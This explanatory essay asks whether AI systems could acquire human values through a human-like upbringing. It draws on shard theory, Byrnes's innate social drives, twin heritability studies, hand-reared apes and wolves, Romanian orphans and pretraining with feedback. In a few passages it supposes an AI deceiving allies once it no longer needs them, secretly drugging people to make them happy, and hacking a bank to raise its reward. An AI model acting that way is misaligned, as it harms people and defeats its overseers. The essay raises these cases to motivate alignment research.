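On AXRP, Pope made a substantial concession. He described an experiment, published by Robinson and Berridge in 2013, in which researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and kept away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a substance that imitates the physical effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it.

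Simple reinforcement can't explain this. The rats' only experiences with the sprayer had been unpleasant, so credit assignment should have taught them to avoid it. Pope favours an explanation that he takes from Byrnes:

1. Genes set up a circuit whose job is to predict one particular signal, the taste of salt water in the mouth.
2. As the rat gains experience, this predictor learns which activity in the world model comes before the taste. In this experiment, it learns to respond to the sprayer.
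3. When the rat's body runs short of salt, another innate mechanism makes whatever the predictor responds to attractive.

A small calculation shows why this works at once. Let m be the strength of the predictor's response to the sprayer, starting at 0, and suppose that each spray closes half of the remaining gap to 1:

Δm = 0.5(1 − m).

After three sprays, m is 0.875. Let the sprayer's attraction be k × m, where k is −1 when the rat has enough salt and +1 when it doesn't. The injection changes k, so the attraction jumps from −0.875 to +0.875 before the rat has tasted anything new. A learner that had stored only a value of −0.875 for the sprayer would keep avoiding it until it happened to try it again.

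Pope calls the predictor a "learned pointer" into the world model. Genes encode nothing about laboratory sprayers, but the innate need for salt can still direct the rat to one. He thinks genes provide such mechanisms for needs that an animal can't safely learn about by trial and error. A salt-deprived rat that had to discover the cure by exploring would probably die first.

Filan objected that this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the brain has to remember what kind of reward each thing brought as well as whether it was good or bad. Pope didn't see a deep difference. In his view, the brain ordinarily favours behaviour that leads to high reward, and in this case it favours behaviour that scores highly on a salt detector. However, a rat built with only a single reward signal would ignore the sprayer.

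Pope extended the idea to much more complicated traits. Studies of separated twins seem to suggest that genes affect how religious someone is, and Filan asked how they could. Pope answered that genes only need to identify some signal that tends to accompany religion. Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp can distinguish emotions better than chance, so an innate circuit might be able to detect roughly how much awe someone is feeling. People whose circuits give more reward for awe might be drawn to religion, or to something like it.

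The case of awe is speculative, but together with the rat evidence it narrows Turner's conclusion. Genes may be unable to specify where a concept will form, but they can still attach feelings to the concept if it reliably predicts a signal that an innate circuit can detect, such as the taste of salt. An innate dislike of cheats would have to rely on some other signal that tends to accompany cheating.

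### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes has built a theory of the whole brain around this division between inborn signals and learned concepts. He presents it in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series that began in 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as broadly capable as a person, and a "brain-like" one would learn and think by principles similar to the brain's.

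In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out random, so at first it produces nothing more useful than twitches. The steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains specific rules set by genes. Some directly control the body, such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps". Others control learning, for example by issuing reward for food when the body is undernourished.

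Byrnes argues that each part needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape that grows larger overhead is often a bird about to attack, so mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from such shapes. This circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because it's unpredictable which cortical neurons will come to represent those shapes, if any do. Mice instead detect them in the brainstem, where the wiring is predictable.

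The steering subsystem explains why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, and a person's rewards high social status. Similarly, the same learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on its data and reward signal. Byrnes thinks all motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. Learned goals, such as getting out of debt, develop from both innate drives and experience.

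The theory has some outside support. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. The article's author had suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes likewise thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives. Each drive might be simple, but dozens of them would be much more to copy than rewards for sugar and smiles.

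### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks some of these drives are social. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a circuit for them, centred on a few groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides this hypothetical circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

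| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone the observer admires | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their liking and admiration feel good, and their blame feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

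Turner's argument raises a difficulty for this proposal, because a friend's suffering is a learned concept, especially when the friend is in another country. Byrnes's answer resembles the explanation for the rats. An innate signal turns on when another person is present, and a predictor learns to anticipate that signal from activity elsewhere in the brain. Eventually, just thinking about the friend turns it on.

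He uses the example of a spider to explain why this matters. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, someone who saw a big one could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they couldn't see. But if the predictor comes before the reward circuitry, the thought of a spider nearby causes real punishment each time, so the fear lasts. Concern for an absent friend can last in the same way, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant.

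If this is correct, an innate circuit comes to respond to thoughts about one's friends and family, which is close to one of the detectors Turner lists as impossible. Turner could reply that the circuit acquires this response through learning, so genes still don't specify the concept directly. But the practical conclusion changes, because a network that went through a human childhood would lack this kind of concern unless someone gave it the predictor, the signal that trains it and the rewards that depend on it.

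Shard theory explains people's weak concern about distant strangers by where past rewards for kindness occurred. Byrnes instead proposes that sympathy depends partly on bodily arousal, which reflects how important the other person seems. A report about a stranger causes little arousal, and so little sympathy. Both explanations fit Singer's example of the drowning child, and both could be partly true.

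Sympathy can also make people behave badly. Another person's suffering is unpleasant, which gives people a reason to relieve it but also a reason to look away. They may convince themselves that the sufferer is fine, doesn't matter much, or is an enemy who deserves it. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward partly explains why people don't look away more often, since they enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate.

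Sympathy alone would favour secretly putting an effective antidepressant in an unhappy friend's drink. Approval Reward discourages this, and Byrnes thinks it usually outweighs sympathy. A machine built with only sympathy might therefore secretly drug people to make them happier.

Approval Reward also has gaps. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post about Approval Reward, a reader argued that the drive can sustain an existing norm but can't explain how people began to enforce it. The origin of enforcement is particularly puzzling for harmless offences such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied with a model in which such social patterns first arise for non-social reasons.

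### Learning about kindness without becoming kind

Byrnes argues that an intelligent learner with a decent upbringing won't necessarily come to care about people, which makes social drives more important. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, a few of whom he has known well. They understand the world, make elaborate plans and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but honour doesn't motivate them.

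Byrnes thinks a system with brain-like learning but different rewards could understand ethics perfectly well and not care about it. He compares it to a person who is told that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. The person can keep asking why, and at some point the reasons have to reach something they already find motivating. For most people, Byrnes thinks, innate drives such as sympathy and a sense of fairness supply that motivation. A system without them might behave well to win allies, but it would stop when it no longer needed those allies.

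Sociopaths show that someone can be highly intelligent without the usual social feelings. They are weaker evidence that reward circuitry is responsible, since they may differ from other people in many ways.

Parents can't easily make up for missing drives, because they don't control a child's rewards. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes describes a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding but whose parents praise obedience. The child gets the inborn reward exactly when he has a defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. His parents praise him only a few times a day, sometimes after bad behaviour they didn't notice, and he may not even enjoy the praise. Byrnes also thinks that innate rewards differ between people and are partly heritable, so two children can learn different lessons from the same parents.

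In his view, people keep learning after they leave home. They meet new friends, change jobs and discover what suits their own reward circuitry, even if their parents discouraged it. He allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. A commenter reasonably objected that a lifetime is too short to try everything. Early experience influences what people try next, so its effects can last even when innate rewards determine which habits they keep.

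Learned kindness could fade through the prediction error described in the previous section. Suppose the two-choice learner has received one reward for helping, so its probability of helping in the same scene is 0.73. It now expects a reward of 1, but it helps again and gets nothing. The prediction error is −1, each of the two weights falls from 0.5 to 0.23, and the probability of helping drops to 0.61. If the learner felt sympathy, the child's relief would itself be rewarding, and no adult would need to keep praising the learner.

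This fading happens only while the learner keeps learning. If developers fix a network's connections after training, its kindness can't fade in this way, however it arose. So Byrnes's argument is a greater problem for a system that keeps learning in the world, as people do, than for one whose training has ended.

Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), thinks that sympathy needs no special circuitry because empathy follows from how brains learn to predict reward. Someone who has burned their hand has learned that burns are bad. Seeing another person's burned hand activates many of the same concepts, so the learned prediction of something bad carries over to the other person.

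Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things with a lot in common. Tofu and feta look alike, but a person can love one and dislike the other. A child may flinch at first when someone else gets burned, but the child's own hand doesn't hurt, so without an innate social drive the child should learn not to mind other people's burns. Byrnes's reply seems right about a learner that receives plenty of feedback. Millidge's mechanism might still create an initial tendency towards kindness, but something else would have to sustain it.

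### Yudkowsky's lever

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this argument in 2008 in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, his essay on Read the Sequences. The title comes from a science fiction story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. Their captain finds the lever that controls this ability, pries it off and installs it on his own ship, where it works. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

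Yudkowsky argues that parental love affects children because they are built to respond to it. We overlook this machinery because nearly every child has it, whereas the love varies from family to family and is easier to notice. He compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The animal needs genes for growing fur, detecting cold, and connecting the two, even though the cold appears to produce the coat. A response that depends on the environment therefore takes more genetic machinery than one that happens regardless.

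Yudkowsky gives children's language as an example of how much the learner contributes. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages without consistent grammar develop a true language with consistent grammar, so they aren't simply copying what they hear. He also argues that what parents can teach depends on the creature they are teaching, and gives "raising a fish as a Mormon" as an example of what wouldn't work.

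Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cares only about making paperclips would still care only about paperclips after a loving childhood. He adds that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming it to become nice if its parents are kind, so anyone who can't do the first can't do the second.

Yudkowsky argues convincingly that how a learner responds to kindness depends on how it is built, and that someone has to choose that design. He is less convincing about how much has to be built in for each response. He imagines programmers writing code, line by line, to make an AI resent its low status. But a general learning algorithm can produce many responses without separate code for each, just as a program that multiplies any two numbers can be shorter than one that makes an exception for 6 × 13. Modern language models, for example, learn grammar from text without anyone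 programming it in. So the innate part could be far smaller than Yudkowsky suggests, as long as it includes whatever makes kindness matter to the child.

### A simple circuit that nobody can write yet

Shard theorists can therefore agree that the lever needs machinery, but answer that the machinery is simple. Turner's argument gives them some reason to think so, since genes can connect reward only to signals that innate circuits can detect. But he means simple compared with a circuit that detects high status, just as the code for training a network is simple compared with the trained network. Simple machinery can still be hard to find, because there are many possible alternatives that are just as simple.

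Getting one small detail of the circuit wrong could make an otherwise well-designed system cruel. In Byrnes's sketch, one setting marks another person as friend or enemy. Switching it from friend to enemy takes very little, but makes that person's suffering feel good instead of bad.

Natural selection specified these circuits in people, but developers would have to specify them in an AI system, and Byrnes doubts that they will without a deliberate effort. He divides the possible innate drives into three groups: those that general intelligence requires, other human drives, and drives that evolution never produced. Developers will have to include the first group, which may include curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human faces and speech. They will be tempted to use the third group because it includes obviously useful rewards, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. That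 reward would work well until the system could hack the bank. Sympathy, love and guilt are in the second group, so developers can build a capable system without them.

Jeff Hawkins, who works on both neuroscience and AI, expects little danger from machines modelled on the cortex because the cortex has no goals of its own. He compares it to a map, which does nothing by itself. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only the cortex-like part. A useful AGI will also need a steering subsystem, and the danger depends on what someone puts in it.

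One of his proposals is to build human-like social drives into that subsystem. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he calls the result "social-instinct AGI" and distinguishes it from "controlled AGI", whose motivations would aim at whatever its designers chose. In the conclusion of his series, he gives his top rating, five stars, to research on how human social instincts work. According to a summary in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the revised conclusion also prioritizes designing reward functions, the artificial counterparts of innate drives.

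The proposal has an attraction that a faithful copy of the brain lacks, because designers could strengthen sympathy and leave out spite. But it also needs several things that nobody has yet:

- A confirmed account of the human drives. Byrnes's compassion circuit is a hypothesis, and he says that nobody currently knows how the brain implements any of the drives related to altruism. The real circuits could turn out to be a complicated mess.
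- A translation into software. In Byrnes's sketch, sympathy depends on bodily arousal, and a machine would need something to play that part.
- A way to direct the drives at the right beings. People ignore the suffering of slaves and worry about teddy bears. In Byrnes's opinion, the engineer Blake Lemoine made the second kind of mistake when he tried to help LaMDA, Google's chatbot.
- Evidence that the drives would still work in a system far more powerful than the people around it. Human kindness mostly developed among rough equals, and it is often unreliable in people with great power over others.

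Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write any innate drive that would definitely keep an AGI under control, including a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants.

Pope and Turner could also answer that a rough copy of the reward circuitry might be enough. Engineers can already build a detector for smiling faces and connect it to reward, much as Hibbard proposed in 2001. If reward shapes values without becoming their target, as Turner argues, a learner that has such a detector and is raised among people might come to care about the people and not only their smiles. People's innate drives differ quite a lot, yet most people still turn out reasonably decent, which gives some support to the idea that a rough copy is enough.

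Even so, all of those people started with working human drives, and the existence of sociopaths suggests that some differences in those drives matter a great deal. A smile detector might be close enough to the human drives, or it might leave out exactly what sociopaths lack. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the other human drives are.

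## Children, apes and wolves raised in similar homes

Researchers can estimate how much inheritance matters without knowing what the human drives are. They compare learners who had similar upbringings but different genes, or similar genes but very different upbringings. Twins, hand-reared animals and children from orphanages all allow these comparisons, and twins have already come up in an argument about shard theory.

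### Miller's objection

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a criticism of shard theory. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory because, under it, people start with a few crude innate rewards and learn everything else. He thought including those rewards made little difference, since even the most radical behaviourists of the twentieth century accepted that sugar is rewarding.

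Miller relied on behaviour genetics, particularly its estimates of heritability, the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic variation. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Miller argued that values, including abstract political, religious and moral ones, follow the same pattern.

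Miller also thought shard theory gets the timing of genetic influence wrong. If genes set up a reward system before birth and experience does the rest, he reasoned, genetic influence should fade as people grow up, but heritability often rises with age. Some inherited differences, such as those in sexual jealousy or in how people treat their own children, can't appear until puberty or parenthood. He also pointed to brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, which he took to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out locally random.

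### How twins separate genes from homes

Identical twins share virtually all of their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes are the obvious explanation.

The classical method turns this into arithmetic. Let rMZ be the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. A correlation of 1 means that twins match perfectly, and 0 means that they are no more alike than strangers. Let h² be the heritability and c² the share of variation that comes from the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children from one home alike. Then

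rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of h², so

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ.

In a made-up example, a trait has a correlation of 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Heritability is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, and the shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05. The remaining 0.55 is the non-shared environment, which covers everything that makes identical twins from one home differ, such as different friends, illnesses and errors in the questionnaire.

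The method assumes that a shared home increases similarity equally for identical and fraternal twins. Suppose instead that people treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.05 to their correlation. Without that extra similarity, the correlation would be 0.40, heritability would be 0.30 and the shared environment 0.10. A quarter of the estimated heritability therefore came from an error of 0.05 in one correlation. Researchers can drop the assumption by adding data on more distant relatives. However, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that if parents pass on culture at the same rate as genes, the two look identical in the data unless some families have been separated, for example by adoption.

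Separated twins are especially useful because, if identical twins grew up in unrelated homes, c² drops out of the first equation and their correlation directly estimates heritability. In 1990 Waller and colleagues studied religious interests, attitudes and values in 53 pairs of identical twins and 31 pairs of fraternal twins who had grown up apart, along with twins who had grown up together. According to *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a later twin study of values, Waller and colleagues found heritabilities of 41% to 52% across five measures. But separated twins are rare, and adoption agencies don't place children at random.

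### Values, religion and morals

Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all published twin studies of human values. It grouped the values along two scales, one from concern for others to concern for one's own success, and the other from openness to change to conservation. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. The statistically significant heritabilities ran from 24.5% to 85.7%, which is too wide a range for a single figure to describe values as a whole. Leaving out the non-significant results pushes the range upwards. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

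Religion shows the change with age that Miller described. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as adolescents. The table applies the two formulas to the correlations, as quoted in Discover Magazine's *Heritability of religiosity*.

| Religiousness | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
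| In adolescence, from memory | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| In adulthood | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Koenig and colleagues found a similar pattern with a fuller statistical model. Genes explained 12% of the variation in religiousness in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while the share explained by shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. The men may have misremembered how religious they were as adolescents, but a later study that followed female twins over time also found that genetic influence increased. So did a meta-analysis by the psychologist Christian Kandler, described in the University of Bremen's *Religiousness is in our genes, our religious confession is not*. As the influence of the childhood family declines, other people become more important, especially life partners.

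Political conservatism changes in much the same way. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, a twin study of political attitudes, describes earlier research that found no sign of genetic influence before age 20 and clear signs afterwards. In twins raised apart, the heritability of conservatism was 0.56.

The evidence on moral judgement is less consistent. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. The first direct twin test of these foundations found little evidence that they are heritable. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist best known for the theory, reviewed the manuscript in 2014 and blamed the result on poor measurement in the twin survey. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) used moral dilemmas instead and found consistent, significant heritability. Whether a moral trait looks heritable therefore appears to depend on how researchers ask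 about it.

A recent twin study bears on shard theorists' favourite example, people's weak concern for distant strangers. The psychologist Timothy Bates gave 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from Brisbane a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports a heritability of 58% for "impartial beneficence", the commitment to everyone's well-being without favouring any person or group, and 42% for the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. The shared environment mattered little for either. If people differed in their concern for strangers mainly because some parents praised it and others didn't, twins from one home should be alike whether or not they are identical. The result is evidence against that version of the shard account, but it is compatible with one in which children get different amounts of innate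 reward from the same acts of kindness.

### Learned values can be heritable

Heritability describes differences within a population. As the University of Gothenburg explains for autism, a heritability of 74% doesn't mean that genes cause 74% of one person's autism. It also doesn't measure the importance of anything that everybody inherits. Genes give people two hands, yet the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one in an accident. If everyone had the same innate capacity for sympathy, twin studies wouldn't detect it, but an engineer trying to reproduce human values would still have to copy it.

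Heritability also doesn't show how genes affect a value. The two-choice learner from the section on reinforcement can acquire a value that is both completely learned and completely heritable. Suppose genes set only r, the reward a learner gets when a child it has helped stops crying. One learner has r = 1 and another r = 2. Both start with a 0.50 probability of helping, and both help one child whose face they can see. Afterwards, the first learner's probability of helping in the same scene is 0.73, and the second's is 0.88. For a child out of sight, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.73.

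If everyone in a population had this one experience and only r varied, the heritability of helpfulness would be 1, even though nobody started out more helpful than anyone else. Heritability would be 0 if only experience varied, even though nobody would have learned to help without the innate reward.

Pope and Turner replied to Miller that they were surprised he took them for blank-slate theorists and that they should have been clearer. Their guess of an even split between genes and environment covers values too. They said shard theory itself doesn't predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

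In their view, genetic influence still comes mainly through the reward circuitry. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of someone whose genes make sugar unusually rewarding, and who learns to want ice cream in a place that sells it. He expected genes to influence which religion someone follows much less than they influence most other traits.

Turner suggested that genes could also act through the settings of the learning process, which machine-learning engineers call hyperparameters. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he thinks genes are unlikely to encode any mathematics. They might instead set a better learning rate in the brain regions that usually end up doing mathematics, or slightly change how neurons there first connect. He expects similar explanations for heritable biases.

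Byrnes, who also commented on Miller's essay, said he finds twin studies compelling. He argues that people take years to discover what suits their innate rewards, in which case heritability should rise with age. A sheltered child whose rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, for example, can't become an authoritarian until she encounters them. Byrnes admitted that he doesn't know what kind of innate reward could have this effect. He also thinks that innate rewards change as the body matures, as when sex drive increases at puberty. If he is right, an engineer copying human rewards would also have to copy how they change with age.

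Byrnes pointed to the word "locally" in shard theory's assumption about the cortex. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, has a lot of structure before training. Its layers connect in a fixed order, and it treats nearby pixels differently from distant ones. But its connection strengths start out random, and it has to learn everything it knows about images. Byrnes thinks genes lay out the cortex in a similar way, which makes particular regions likely to learn particular kinds of pattern.

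These replies answer the objection that shard theory contradicts the twin data. They are less helpful to someone who wants to reproduce human values without copying the brain's architecture. Inherited differences in values could come from differences in rewards, learning settings or the layout of the cortex, and the twin correlations would look the same in each case. A reader of Miller's essay asked how far an AI's settings could differ from a person's before it stopped sharing human values. Twin studies can't settle this, because every twin has a human brain.

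Estimates from twin studies are also limited to the kinds of homes that twins grow up in. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports that genes typically explain 30% to 60% of the variation in psychological traits, and the shared environment less than 15%. These small family effects come mostly from comparing one ordinary home with another. Children in the same home also have different learning histories, partly because of their genes. For example, the same mother treats an easy-going baby and an irritable one differently. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that measures of the environment, including parenting, have an average heritability of about 25%.

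*Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* studied 2,237 Danish twins. Fraternal twins were nearly as alike as identical twins on most questions about religion, so family environment seemed to have a large influence. Personal belief and prayer showed more genetic influence than going to church. These results depend on the population, since the same genes could have a weaker or stronger effect in a country where religion plays a different role.

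### A chimpanzee in the nursery

Raising an animal like a human child tests a far larger difference in inheritance than any twin study can. In June 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, into their Florida home and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed, cuddled and scolded the two in the same way, and tested them regularly.

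Gua adapted well. She wore shoes, ate with a spoon, and kissed the Kelloggs to make up after misbehaving. At first she followed spoken instructions better than Donald did, but by the end the Kelloggs counted 107 phrases that he responded to and 95 that she did. Gua never learned to speak, although Winthrop Kellogg tried to teach her to say "papa". Donald picked up some of her food barks.

The Kelloggs had hoped to find out how human an ape could become. Living in a human home gave Gua many human habits and a strong attachment to the people in it, but not language. Later attempts that lasted longer did little better. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy in the 1940s and 1950s, and after years of training she could say about four words, none of them clearly.

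This is weak evidence about values. Gua was one animal, she had spent her first months with other chimpanzees, and the experiment ended long before either she or Donald could have developed much of a morality. Her failure to speak may partly reflect the shape of a chimpanzee's throat and its poor control over its voice. Still, children learn most of their culture's views about right and wrong through language, so a learner that can't acquire language will miss that part of a human upbringing even if it lives in the same house.

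### Wolves and dogs

Wolves and dogs are better suited to comparison because they are close relatives and researchers can raise whole litters. In Hungary, Topál and colleagues (2005) compared 13 wolf puppies with 11 dog puppies. People took both groups from their mothers within days of birth and raised each puppy by hand, with almost constant contact. A third group of puppies grew up as ordinary pets.

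When the pups were 16 weeks old, the researchers gave them a version of the Strange Situation, a test designed for human infants. Each pup is in an unfamiliar room while its owner and a stranger come and go. An attached infant plays more when its mother is there, looks for her when she leaves and greets her when she returns. The dogs treated their owners differently from the stranger in these ways, with little difference between hand-reared dogs and ordinary pets. The wolves showed no such pattern, although a person had looked after each of them since its first days. Topál and colleagues concluded that domestication had given dogs a capacity for attachment to people that wolves lack.

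A later experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) in Sweden raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs by hand under identical conditions and gave them the same kind of test at 23 weeks. The wolves distinguished the familiar person from the stranger as well as the dogs did, and showed similar attachment. The test stressed the wolves more than the dogs, and the familiar person's presence calmed the wolves. Both studies had small samples, and the animals' ages differed, so it isn't clear why the results conflict. At least some wolves can bond with a person with the right upbringing.

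The difference in understanding human gestures looks more robust. Salomons and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, aged between 5 and 18 weeks. The upbringings favoured the wolves, because people had fed them and slept beside them from about ten days old, while most of the dogs still lived with their mothers and littermates and saw much less of people. In the main test, someone hid food in one of two bowls and then pointed to it or put a small wooden block beside it. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 consistently chose the right bowl, while none of 26 wolf puppies did better than chance.

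The dogs were also much more willing to approach a stranger, and they made more eye contact. The wolves did about as well on tests of memory and self-control, so they weren't less intelligent. If a puppy finds people more interesting or less frightening, it will watch them more and learn more from the same upbringing. But in 2008 Udell and colleagues found that some adult wolves used to people followed pointing at least as well as pet dogs. So inheritance may affect how early and easily an animal learns from people more than whether it can learn from them at all.

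### Human children without a normal upbringing

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied the opposite case, children with an ordinary human inheritance but very little of an ordinary upbringing. In the 1990s, Romania's state orphanages had many children and few staff, who worked in shifts and had little time to comfort or play with the children. Many of the children had no particular adult who looked after them.

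In 2001 Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah assessed 136 children between 6 and 31 months old who were living in six institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half of them to foster families, whom the project recruited, trained and paid because the city had almost no foster care. The other 68 received the usual care. The study also compared these children with a group who had always lived with their own families. Children normally leave an orphanage because someone chose them, perhaps for being healthy or affectionate. Here chance decided who left, so the two randomly assigned groups should have the same inherited traits on average.

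At age three and a half, 49% of the foster children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18% of the children in usual care and 65% of those who had never lived in an institution. Teachers rated the children's social skills at age eight. Children who moved to a foster family before they were 20 months old did as well as those who had never lived in an institution, while children who moved later did no better than those in usual care. The 20-month cut-off comes from comparing children who moved at different ages, so it is less certain than the overall benefit of fostering.

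The finding most closely related to values came at age 12 and concerned callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings. Children who had spent time in institutions had more of these traits than children who hadn't. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer of them than boys assigned to usual care, but the researchers found no such effect among girls. Byrnes attributes similar traits in sociopaths to innate circuits. The results for the Bucharest boys suggest that a child may have those circuits and still show little concern for others if nobody has cared for him.

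These figures probably understate the effect of a foster home. The researchers kept comparing the children by their original assignment, even though many in the usual-care group later left the institutions for families of their own or government foster care.

The Bucharest results also show that upbringing can have a large effect on attachment, even though twin studies can suggest otherwise. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024) describes the largest genetic study of attachment in adults, which found heritabilities of 45% and 39% for its two dimensions and no effect of the shared environment. The results differ partly because adult questionnaires and observations of toddlers don't measure quite the same thing, but mainly because twin studies cover a narrower range of homes. Most families in twin studies give children at least one adult who loves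 them, whereas only some of the children in Bucharest had one.

### What the animals can't separate

Human care didn't turn Gua into a child or the wolves into dogs. The children in Romanian institutions had human genes, but many of them failed to develop ordinary human attachments. Neither a human upbringing nor a human inheritance is enough by itself. This is evidence against the simplest hope about raising an AI, that affection and good examples will produce human values in any learner that is clever enough. But it doesn't show which part of the inheritance an engineer should copy, because wolves and dogs differ both in what they find rewarding and in how their brains are laid out.

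A breeding experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 comes closest to testing reward alone. He bred silver foxes only for how calmly and willingly they approached people. After several decades, the tame foxes' young followed human pointing about as well as dog puppies did, although nobody had selected them for that. This suggests that a fairly small change in fear and friendliness can make an animal learn much more from people. But later brain scans showed that the tame foxes' brains also differed in structure from those of ordinary farm foxes.

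The Bucharest project, which varied upbringing, has a similar problem. Scans at around age nine showed that children who had lived in institutions had less grey matter than children who had always lived with their families. Neglect had changed how their brains grew as well as what they learned, so even moving randomly chosen children to new homes changed more than their learning history.

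## Learning by predicting text and by imitating people

Gua and the wolves lived among people and stayed different from them. Language models are closer to the reverse case, since they have no bodies, homes or parents, yet often talk and reason much as people do. Pope thinks their training already resembles human learning in the ways that matter.

### Mostly prediction, then a little reward

Pope compares pretraining to the brain's prediction of its sensory input, and the short stage of reinforcement learning that follows to the brain's reward circuitry. On AXRP, he admitted that the data are very different, since nobody gives children academic papers and asks them to predict the next word.

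Pope's most direct evidence comes from brain recordings. Researchers recorded activity in people's language areas while they read or heard text, and ran the same text through a language model. A weighted sum of the model's internal signals could predict the recordings. In some studies, the predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed, and those from a network with random connection strengths were much worse. Another study found a closer match when the model had learned to predict several words ahead, which is probably nearer to what the brain does.

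This is good evidence that prediction leads brains and networks to represent language in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about values. Two people can understand a sentence about a stranger's pain equally well and care about it very differently, as Byrnes's example of sociopaths shows.

Pope based his claim that current practice is close enough to make an artificial childhood unnecessary on his view of reinforcement. He thinks pretraining gives a model a wide range of possible behaviour, and reinforcement makes the highly rated part of that range the default, roughly as a well-written prompt does. He considered adding more reinforcement of a model's "thoughts", which would be more like the brain, but decided that this mostly happens already.

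### Feedback from the first day

One difference that did bother Pope was that developers usually add rewards only after pretraining, whereas a child's reward circuitry is active as the child grows up. He therefore welcomed *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which reported an experiment that supplied feedback throughout pretraining.

Pope credited this work to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and took it as a sign of how Anthropic trains them, but only two of the eight authors, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, list Anthropic as an affiliation. Both also list New York University. The other affiliations are the University of Sussex, Northeastern University and the research organisation FAR AI. The models were small, with 124 million connection strengths, and were unrelated to Claude.

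Korbak and colleagues wanted to reduce three kinds of output: offensive language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. For each kind, they used a program to score every sentence or line of the training text, then compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores.

The best method overall was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line, according to its score. The model learns to predict the text together with the markers. After training, the user starts the model off with the "good" marker. The average score for offensive language fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on most language tests, but not as well at writing working code.

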